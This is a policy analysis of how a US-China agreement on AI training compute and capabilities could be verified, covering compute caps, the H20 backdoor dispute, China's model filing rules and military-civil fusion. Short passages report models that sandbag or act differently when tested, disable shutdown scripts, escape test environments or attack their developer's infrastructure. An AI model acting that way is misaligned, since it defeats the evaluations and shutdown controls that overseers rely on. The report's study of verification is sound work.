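If a verifier reran a model and got a different output, the developer used to be able to blame small rounding differences between computers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier who knows the relevant settings can predict outputs down to the last bit across several generations of Nvidia chips. The experiments covered models answering queries, not training. Someone would have to repeat them on Huawei's chips before the method could help verify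 work on much of China's domestic hardware.

Such reruns need a site that both parties trust. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and secure together, so that neither could take data out. They say a realistic plan for one still needs to be researched.

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the rerun. The developer's computer would produce a proof that it had run a computation correctly, and the verifier could check the proof without seeing the inputs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats such proofs only as a fallback, "if and when they mature", and prefers reruns in isolated facilities. Dong is therefore right in principle that modern cryptography can already provide private proofs, but too optimistic about using them for a frontier training run.

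### Tests by third parties

The two governments would first agree on which dangerous capability to test for and what score counts as a violation. One laboratory would then test the model, and a second would repeat the test to check the result. The test shows what the model can do, while its weights, its training data and the methods used to build it can stay secret.

The test questions may need protection as well. As Harack notes, a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass the test. Some of the questions would have to be kept secret even from the country being tested. Beijing might accept that only if Chinese scientists had helped write the rest.

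Companies and government institutes already run such tests, so they are among the most mature tools. Testing closed models confidentially is harder, because an auditor who investigates an unexpected answer may learn more than the parties to the agreement intended. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do this work, since operators could wipe the agents' memory afterwards, but are unsure when agents will be reliable enough.

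Anyone can already test the Chinese models whose weights are public, so Beijing's consent to third-party tests of those models would be weak evidence that it would allow tests of unreleased ones.

### Interviews with staff

Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could open a secure office near an AI company, which would regularly send employees there. All visits would last the same length of time, so that nobody stood out for having talked longer. Each employee could use a computer whose screen neither the verifier nor the company could see to read the part of the company's declaration that covered their work. The verifier would then ask whether the declaration was accurate, with limits on the questions to protect trade secrets.

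Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could restrict a forbidden project to a small group of loyal people, and the number of witnesses will fall as AI systems take over more of the research. Inspectors could use interviews now, but nobody knows how often they would expose a state determined to hide a project.

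### Checking a cap of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose China and the United States capped each training run at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 25 times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would reach the cap in about 289 days, and 100,000 chips would reach it in about 29 days.

A verifier would need some facts about each site but could leave others secret.

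| Subject | What the operator must declare | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, type and location | Unrelated equipment in the building |
| Each large training run | Dates, chip-hours and total operations | The model's purpose and performance |
| Model, code and data | Fingerprints made during training | The contents, though a sealed facility may rerun samples |
| Other work on the chips | Chip-hours and evidence of the type of work | Users' questions and the answers |

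If a verifier visited the smaller site every 90 days, the chips there could complete at most 31 per cent of a maximum-size run between visits. But a developer can save a partly trained model and resume training later or at another site. The verifier would therefore have to track each model from one visit to the next, which is one purpose of the fingerprints.

The larger site could complete more than 12 such runs in a year, so counting its chips would show very little about how they were used. Suppose its operator declares one training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a 29-day period. That run should take about 21 million chip-hours, or 30 per cent of the site's capacity in that period. If power meters show that the chips were busy 90 per cent of the time, the operator has to account for the other 60 per cent of capacity, perhaps by showing that it was used to answer users' questions.

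The larger site could perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, so a 10 per cent error in the verifier's estimate could hide an entire run above the cap. To rule this out, the error would have to be below 8 per cent at this site and below 0.8 per cent at a site with a million chips.

The figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second is also uncertain. A developer that got 5 × 10¹⁴ out of the same chips could reach the cap in 23 days instead of 29. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers assume efficient use, so that a developer gains no hidden capacity by running its chips more efficiently than expected. Because an honest but inefficient operator would then seem to have unexplained chip-hours, they propose giving such operators technical help, which they acknowledge would be a form of technology transfer. The US government would probably object to teaching Chinese developers to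 get more out of their chips.

Declaring the total number of operations used in training can also reveal secrets. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the data. A rival who knew that a run took 10²⁶ operations and guessed that it used 17 trillion tokens could infer that the model had about a trillion parameters. The operator could avoid this by giving the exact total only to a sealed computer, which would report whether the run was under the cap.

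Stricter caps on training compute need closer monitoring. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a cluster of 100,000 chips could reach in about seven hours. A higher cap would require less intrusive monitoring but would also allow much more capable models.

### What narrow checks could miss

A cap on compute limits danger only indirectly. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, so a model below the cap may eventually do what the cap was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot stop this indefinitely, but they think it could give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

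Tests of a model's capabilities address the danger more directly, but they examine only the model that the developer provides. Fingerprints can confirm that it is the same model the public uses, but not that it performed as well as it could. Dong warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Harack and colleagues list deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, among the open-ended problems in evaluating models, and neither a better chip nor a neutral data centre would solve it.

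Undeclared sites are a problem for almost every monitoring tool. A power meter, for example, works only where someone has installed it. To find hidden clusters, a verifier could track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction and compare the results with satellite images, suppliers' records and staff reports. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace. To be cautious, Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over several distant data centres without losing much efficiency. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each could then reach the cap as quickly as one large cluster, so an agreement would have to cover smaller sites too. Sites with military users would be even more difficult.

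For these reasons, Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, within political limits. So at present, the agreements that are easiest to verify restrict AI development the least.

China's objections might also differ by tool. Sealed computers could protect a company's methods, and perhaps keep foreigners from reading training data that the party considers sensitive. But rerunning a computation means storing its inputs, which could include government documents or users' conversations. Baker and colleagues suggest storing data only briefly and letting owners keep sensitive data themselves. Such rules would reduce the risk of a leak, provided Beijing trusted the equipment.

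### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips

A 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip showed how little China trusts American hardware. The H20 was a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for sale in China under American export controls. The Trump administration banned its sale in April and lifted the ban in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks", as Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely.

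The notice from China's cyberspace regulator summoning Nvidia, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited a call by US lawmakers for tracking and location features in exported chips. It also cited American AI experts who had allegedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The regulator asked Nvidia for proof, invoking China's laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

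Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued that its chips should not have such features. That put it at odds with both the Chinese accusation and American proposals for built-in controls.

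After the denial, People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs", and Yuyuantantian wrote that a hardware back door could allow "remote shutdown", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using H20s, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the advice was strongest for work related to government or national security.

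Beijing may have had other motives, since a security warning helps domestic chipmakers whether or not the danger is real. The notice relied on American proposals and statements about what was technically possible, but these do not show that the H20 contained a back door. Still, the fear had some basis, because some American politicians openly wanted exported chips to report their location.

The dispute is therefore a bad sign for on-chip verification. A chip that can prove its location would help a verifier find undeclared clusters, but the Chinese regulator treated the same function as a threat.

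Nvidia could hardly have produced a complete proof anyway. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can feasibly verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip, and the techniques that might do so would destroy it. An inspector could take apart a sample but would have to assume the rest were the same. Washington would face the same problem if China used Huawei's chips to certify its own compliance.

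Separate monitoring devices would be easier to trust. They can be much simpler than AI chips, and factories can make them with older technology that more countries have. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same open design, oversee its manufacture, and keep the devices off the internet. Chinese engineers could dismantle a random sample before installation, and American engineers could inspect other devices afterwards for tampering. Chinese data centres could then keep their existing chips, including any H20s they had bought, without having to trust Nvidia's account of what was inside them.

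## What China's own algorithm and model filing rules show

The regulator that summoned Nvidia over the H20 also reviews Chinese AI products, and companies need its approval before they can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. They give it a description of their training data and let officials test the model with questions. Since Chinese developers are already subject to this scrutiny, an AI agreement might be able to build on it.

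### The 2022 algorithm registry

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, cover software that decides what people see or do, such as a news feed, a search ranking or a dispatch system. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey by the Chinese law firm Han Kun Law Offices, a provider must file its algorithm and carry out a security assessment if the algorithm has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". These terms cover algorithms that could influence what many people think or bring them together to act. In January 2023, rules on synthetic media extended the filing requirement to some firms that only supply the technology.

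Filing, or *bei'an*, is formally a notification. Within ten working days of launching a service, the company submits the algorithm's type and field of use, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. If the file is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number. It then publishes the company's name, the product's name and a short account of how the algorithm works, but not the self-assessment.

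The rules also require companies to keep network logs and give inspectors the technical help and data they need. The inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

### How a chatbot gets cleared

The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, made filing much more like a licence. They use the same public-opinion test, and providers apply through their local cyberspace office, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains. The usual procedure has five steps:

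1. The company checks its training data and its model against a national standard and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the local office, together with its data-labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Officials put their own questions to the model, and the local office forwards the file to the national regulator.
4. The national regulator completes the filing or sends the company back to make changes.
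5. The regulator publishes the names of the service and the company with a filing number, which the company must display in its product.

A company that merely builds an app on somebody else's filed model registers it with the local office instead.

By 31 October 2026 companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, so about 40 per cent of the filings date from the first ten months of 2026. The regulator completed 133 filings in September and October, more than two a day. At that pace officials could hardly spend weeks investigating each service, though few of the services can be frontier models.

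### What the tests measure

Companies use the standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It largely kept the thresholds that the standards committee TC260 had set in a technical document in February 2024.

| Subject of the test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
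| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

"Acceptable" means free of 31 listed risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, and the others include discrimination, unfair business practices and breaches of privacy. The last test in the table is meant to stop a model from passing by refusing to discuss anything remotely political.

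These pass marks suit a regulator concerned with what large numbers of people read. A model that gives 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions still passes, which may be tolerable if those answers are rude or biased. In a test for help with biological weapons, one useful answer to the hardest question could matter more than the other 999 answers. Experts would also need to spend days or weeks trying to break the model's safeguards, since a single prompt may not reveal a dangerous capability.

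The regulator's position in the party-state helps explain the emphasis on content. The regulator's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, the Asia Society notes. Its enforcement also focuses on content. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, it dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

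### Frontier risks enter the official documents

TC260 released version 3.0 of its safety framework on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi and Trump met in Washington. The committee prepared it with research institutes and companies under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Version 2.0 had already covered loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It also recommended more than 30 safety measures, including being able to restore an earlier version of a model and logging the model's operation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

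TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives more detail about misbehaving models. It cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and entered real systems. It warns that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. The framework also lists outsiders' difficulty in auditing safety mechanisms as a weakness of closed models. TC260 probably had American companies in mind, but the same complaint applies to any closed model from a Chinese laboratory.

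The framework is not binding law, so companies do not have to follow it. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. A company that ignored it might have trouble with the regulator later. But no published Chinese rule appears to require companies to test models for dangerous cyber, biological or loss-of-control capabilities before release.

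*China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article in the American newsletter ChinaTalk, observed that the government did not seem to check new models for cyber or biological capabilities, and that Kimi K3 had come out without any apparent close scrutiny. Chinese developers talk to regulators informally, though, so officials may know more than they publish. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by launch. The companies could have tested the rest privately.

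Regulators can write a stricter trigger. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI companions require a security assessment when a service launches, when its technology changes substantially, and when it reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly users, according to a University of Cologne blog on AI regulation. A rule on frontier models could use the same design with a different threshold, such as training compute or a score on a hacking test. A state-led project to build a safety benchmark for models had begun by July, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described its targets as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

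Some Chinese developers have begun to act without a rule requiring it. DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks in early December that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax removed some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model after finding that the model could break published encryption schemes and attack the company's own infrastructure, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). The companies ran these tests and reported the results themselves.

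### Filing as a precedent for verification

The main argument for treating the filing system as a precedent is that it lets officials demand information from providers. Under the 2023 measures, they can require a provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, how people labelled the data and how the algorithm works, and the provider must supply technical support and data. Verifying an AI agreement would require much of the same information, which Chinese companies already have to keep in a form that officials can use. A national inspector could add a few questions about compute and dangerous capabilities, then pass the answers to a foreign partner.

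According to Compliance Week, an American trade publication, Beijing will probably respond to a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by extending the filing system it already runs. Washington, by contrast, had to improvise with export controls. A Chinese negotiator could fairly say that China has a stronger legal basis for opening its laboratories than the United States has for opening its own. Some Chinese experts already ask why Washington presents itself as the leader of the AI safety discussion when it has no basic federal framework, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

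However, companies comply with the filing system because the Chinese state can close them down. Their compliance is very weak evidence of whether that state would cooperate with a foreign government. The US government worries mainly that China would cheat deliberately, and in that case the regulator reviewing the filings would be taking part in the cheating.

The system also covers only services for the public. The 2023 measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could train a model far beyond anything on the market and use it to speed up its own research without having to file it. MiniMax's M4 is a milder case, since the company planned to give the restricted capabilities to selected Chinese research institutions. A foreign partner that received only the results for the public version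 would underestimate what the model can do. ChinaTalk argues that a government could hide a frontier model among ordinary commercial computing more easily than it once hid mines and factories, although China's small circle of leading researchers might notice if colleagues disappeared into a secret project.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. The 2023 measures forbid anyone involved in an assessment or inspection from disclosing state secrets, trade secrets or personal information, or illegally passing them to others. China would need a law or treaty provision that allowed its inspectors to share findings abroad. The United States would need one too, for the same reasons that it is hard to show controlled technology to Chinese inspectors.

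The present files would also be awkward to share. They contain the blocked keywords and the questions a model must refuse, which together show what the party does not want people to discuss. These lists would not help verify a training cap, yet security officials would probably object more to releasing them than to releasing a chip count. Negotiators would do better to create a separate file for frontier models that leaves out political content. It could state how much compute the training took, which dangerous capabilities the inspector tested, how, and with what results.

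### Each state inspects its own laboratories

A separate file would allow an intermediate form of verification. The two governments would agree on a method, which a Chinese inspector would apply to Chinese laboratories and an American inspector to American ones. Each inspector would send its reports to the other side. Each government would check whether the other's inspector was competent and honest, without routinely sending its own people into the other's laboratories.

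China has accepted outside checks on inspectors in finance. In 2022, American accounting inspectors went to Hong Kong to check the firms that had audited Chinese companies. The Americans chose which audits to review, saw unredacted files and interviewed the auditors, with Chinese officials taking part. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed, and Beijing let the inspections continue despite the embarrassing results. But the embarrassment fell on private accounting firms. China's AI inspectors would be part of the state or work closely with it, so an adverse finding about their work would amount to an accusation against the government.

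A report saying only that a model had passed would not persuade Washington or Beijing. The inspector would also have to supply the test questions, all of the model's answers and an account of any attempts to bypass its safeguards. A cryptographic fingerprint could show that the inspector had tested the same model that the developer later used. Each country could also ask the other's inspector to repeat a test while its own experts watched.

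Repeating tests at random would discourage false reports, but the effect would be limited because there are so few frontier models. Suppose the Chinese inspector reports on 20 models in a year and falsifies two of the reports. If the Americans retest five models at random, they have about a 45 per cent chance of including at least one of the two. With ten, the chance rises to 76 per cent. The two sides could reasonably agree to repeat every test on the few most capable models and to sample the rest.

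Blind trials would show whether an inspector was competent. Laboratories that want to analyse evidence of chemical weapons for the OPCW must identify the contents of samples it prepares, both to gain that role and to keep it. Chinese laboratories have passed these tests. An AI equivalent could use a model that researchers had secretly trained to write malicious code or to underperform when it detected a test. If the inspector failed to find the flaw, its reports on real models would deserve less confidence. The trials would not show whether an inspector would report the problems it found.

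None of this would reveal a model that the developer or the state had concealed, so each country would still need evidence from outside the inspector's files. National inspection therefore suits a rule about testing models before release much better than a cap on training. If an American user found that a Chinese model had a capability that contradicted its test report, the error would be public, and Chinese users could expose errors in reports on American models in the same way. But a false report about an internal training run might never be discovered.

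### Who would do the inspecting

China does not yet have an obvious candidate. The Cyberspace Administration has the legal powers and works with CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre, but its experience is in content and data security. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes. According to the Asia Society, it is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

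The most capable of these members may be the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Concordia also runs a platform for monitoring frontier models. In August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. So some people in China can run serious evaluations, but they lack the authority to demand an unreleased model from a company. The Asia Society also sees no sign that they have the ties to the security services needed to test models under classified conditions.

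Independence would be a problem too. ChinaTalk points out that everyone with the technical knowledge to brief the Chinese government on AI also has a stake in the AI race. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another member of the network, both build their own models. The academy is also on the US trade blacklist, which would complicate any exchange with American evaluators.

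The American side is stronger technically but has similar gaps in authority. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from the leading American companies under voluntary agreements. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while the government developed a new testing framework. The National Nuclear Security Administration has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Beijing would have little reason to trust reports from either body without the same checks that Washington would want on a Chinese inspector.

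The evaluators could start comparing their work before either government gives them new powers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, handling models that recognise they are being tested and building secure test environments, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The American centre and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could each test the same Chinese model with public weights, seal their results and then exchange them. Neither would need access to a company's secrets, and any large difference between the two reports would have to come from the method or the people using it.

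## How military-civil fusion complicates declaring and inspecting AI facilities

China's filing rules do not cover the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which offers no chatbots to the public. But the PLA buys many of the models that companies file, and some of the companies, universities and data centres behind those models also serve it. Inspectors visiting China's commercial AI industry would therefore see some of its military work too.

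### What military-civil fusion means

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and infrastructure. Deng Xiaoping began a similar effort in 1978 by encouraging arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, according to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence plans and tried to open military procurement to more private bidders. Officials now use the term less often in public, but their goals appear unchanged.

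Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law also requires organisations and citizens to support and assist intelligence work. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian facilities and equipment in an emergency, so a data centre with no military customers today could serve the military in a war.

### How the military gets commercial AI

Most of the public evidence comes from PLA procurement notices. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership. The contracts were mostly small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The data do not include secret contracts.

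Universities do military work too. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public contracts for military AI in those two years, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. The work included tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones.

The PLA also wants the best-known commercial models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, analyse flight paths and compare images, and another request was for one to command groups of unmanned vehicles. In May 2026 the military asked for comments on a project that would require DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to run on an internal network without internet access, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek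 for cyber drills* (2026). The PLA can run any model with published weights on its own computers, without telling the developer or entering its data centre.

The public record suggests that the military shares models with civilians more often than it shares data centres. Most of the notices that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for chips to be used on the military's own premises. Several were for cloud computing instead, including one from July 2024 for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

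### How far the policy reaches

American officials tend to read military-civil fusion broadly. Fortune (2026) explained that if Beijing obliges private firms to work with the armed forces, the Pentagon could in theory classify almost any Chinese company with an American presence as military. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies grew to 188 entities in June 2026. Alibaba replied that it was not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and Baidu called its listing "entirely baseless", according to WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese*.

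Researchers disagree about how much the policy itself achieves. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* says the policy makes military use of DeepSeek "only ever a matter of time". But it also suggests that private firms won most of the DeepSeek contracts because they respond to the market faster than state-owned ones. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy caused the trend they found. They also note that 11 of the 15 leading suppliers were still state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties.

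The notices suggest that the military's power over companies may be limited. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found them strikingly explicit about sensitive needs, probably because the PLA wanted to attract commercial suppliers. The PLA would have less reason to advertise if it could order any company to help.

Claims about particular companies are harder to judge. A White House memo alleged that Alibaba had given the PLA technical support against targets in the United States but did not identify the targets, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025). In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported that people linked to a PLA cyber unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the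 visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but they did not say what the visitors discussed, according to IANS.

Many Chinese organisations seem to do a little military work alongside a lot of civilian work. This complicates verification because negotiators can't treat the whole industry as civilian or military, as they could if military-civil fusion had either failed or succeeded completely.

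### Which sites to declare

A declaration needs a rule for which sites to list. A rule based on ownership would miss private companies with military contracts. If the rule were based on use, China would have to say which data centres have military customers, and this would identify the PLA's suppliers.

Counting chips avoids this problem because China would declare every site above a certain size, regardless of who used it. An entry would show only that the site was large, which the United States can often already tell from satellite images.

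If military sites were exempt from declaration, American analysts could compare China's list with satellite images and infer that any large data centre missing from it had military users. The exemption would therefore fail to conceal the military connection, and it would also prevent inspectors from checking what happened at those sites.

The threshold also determines how much military research a declaration covers. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips for work that included modelling infrared signatures, according to McFaul and Bresnick. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let a party keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so this laboratory would escape monitoring unless it had one more chip. A threshold of several thousand chips would exempt most such laboratories, but it would also make it easier to spread a large training run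 over many undeclared sites.

### What an inspector at a cloud company might learn

An inspector who checks how a cloud company uses its chips may need billing records, job schedules and network diagrams, any of which could identify a military customer. Even with the names removed, a jump in activity during an exercise near Taiwan would hint at military use.

Washington could use such information against the company. Being on the Pentagon's list brings no direct sanctions, but it can cost a company Pentagon contracts, and from 2027 the restrictions should also cover purchases through other suppliers (*China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban*, 2026). The October ruling concerned only contractors that share lobbyists with Alibaba. Alibaba is still challenging the listing itself in a lawsuit that describes its products as built for retail, logistics and business computing (Daily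 Sabah, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, 2026). An inspector's note about an army customer in an Alibaba data centre would help the Pentagon's lawyers. Promising not to base sanctions on inspection findings would not fully solve this, because officials who had learned where to look could search for the same fact elsewhere.

Military customers also affect a data centre's status in war. Under the law of armed conflict, a civilian building can become a lawful target if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians. A declaration that confirmed military use could help justify an attack, while one that gave only a site's location and size would add little to what an enemy already knew.

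### What Chinese law lets staff say

Several Chinese laws could make an engineer afraid to answer an inspector's questions.

| Law | Provision | Effect on an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law, revised 2024 | Article 13 covers secret matters in defence, the armed forces, and science and technology | Facts about a cluster or its users may be secret |
| Counter-Espionage Law, revised 2023 | Article 4 covers illegally giving foreigners data related to national security, even if it is not a state secret | Technical records may be risky to hand over |
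| Data Security Law, 2021 | Article 36 requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies | Companies may wait for permission |
| Criminal Law | Article 111 punishes illegally supplying state secrets or intelligence abroad, with life imprisonment in the worst cases | Staff have a strong reason to stay silent |

China's 2024 revision of its state secrets law kept the definition of a state secret broad, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024). The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, decides what counts as a state secret in military matters. Neither a cloud company nor the cyberspace regulator could therefore safely approve an answer about a military customer.

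A treaty could authorise some of the answers that these laws otherwise forbid. Article 36, in the English text on the Cyber Policy Portal, requires officials to handle requests from foreign judicial and law enforcement bodies under the treaties China has joined or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. An arms control inspectorate is not obviously either kind of body, so the article may not apply to it. A careful company would probably ask for approval anyway, but Gibson Dunn (2021) pointed out that the law does not name the authority that grants it. China would need to settle in advance which questions staff may answer and who can approve the rest.

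Beijing might accept the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for interviews, under which inspectors question staff with a representative of the host government present. The representative may object that a question is irrelevant, and if the chief inspector insists, the government must reply in writing. An engineer who answers in front of an official is less likely to be prosecuted, but also less likely to reveal that the official is lying. The private interviews that Baker and colleagues propose would be more useful to inspectors, but a Chinese engineer would need great trust in a promise of immunity to discuss military work.

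### Managed access, from chemicals to software

The Chemical Weapons Convention's detailed rules on managed access apply to challenge inspections, in which the inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see in each part of the site. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, let the inspectors choose only some of the rooms to enter or, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to an area. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products.

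In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides is unrelated to the suspected breach. If it covers a tank, for example, it might let inspectors measure the tank and trace the pipes. No real challenge inspection has taken place, so governments have tried these rules only in exercises.

The restriction on samples also works well for AI. A sealed computer can report only whether a training run exceeded a limit, much as an instrument can report only listed chemicals. Inspectors can also use random selection to choose which racks of chips to examine.

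A chemical plant can log off its computers during an inspection without hiding much that inspectors want to know, but in a data centre the computers are the main evidence. Covering equipment also obstructs inspectors more in a data centre. A covered chemical reactor still has a recognisable size and pipes, while a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a model, serving a bank's customers or planning a military exercise.

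Delay would also be a problem. A host can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, although the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving it in the meantime. But an operator can send a model out through a cable, or delete it in minutes. Managed access to software would therefore depend on evidence recorded before anybody became suspicious, such as the fingerprints that network taps store.

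### One data centre under three rules

Suppose a Chinese cloud company has a data centre with 20,000 AI chips. Commercial customers use 18,000 of them, and the PLA rents the other 2,000, which are in a locked room. China and the United States have agreed to cap each training run at 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, different numbers of chips would reach that cap, or a much stricter one, in the following times.

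| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (the military room) | About 4 years | About 14 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | About 3 days |
| 18,000 (the commercial chips) | 161 days | Less than 2 days |

Under full inspection, inspectors would enter the locked room and check the records for all 20,000 chips. This would give the best evidence, but Beijing would almost certainly refuse, or move the PLA's chips to a military base before the agreement took effect. Moving them would make the commercial site easy to inspect but create a military cluster that inspectors could not enter.

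A military exemption would keep inspectors from entering the room or counting its chips. If the room really held only 2,000 chips, the exemption would hardly matter, because those chips would need about four years to reach the cap. But the company could reclassify another 8,000 chips as military, and the 10,000 exempt chips could then complete a forbidden training run in less than ten months.

Under managed access, the inspectors would try to confirm that the room had too little computing power to exceed the cap, without asking what the PLA was doing there. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 2,000 chips need about 2.8 megawatts. A sealed meter could report only whether the room's consumption had ever passed 3 megawatts, which would hide the daily pattern of military work. One inspector could look inside a few randomly chosen cabinets to check the type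 of chip, since newer chips do more work for the same electricity.

The inspectors would also have to consider whether the military chips were secretly helping with a commercial training run, and they could simply assume that they were. The 2,000 military chips would add at most 11 per cent to a run that used all 18,000 commercial chips, and the company could keep its declared runs far enough below the cap to allow for this.

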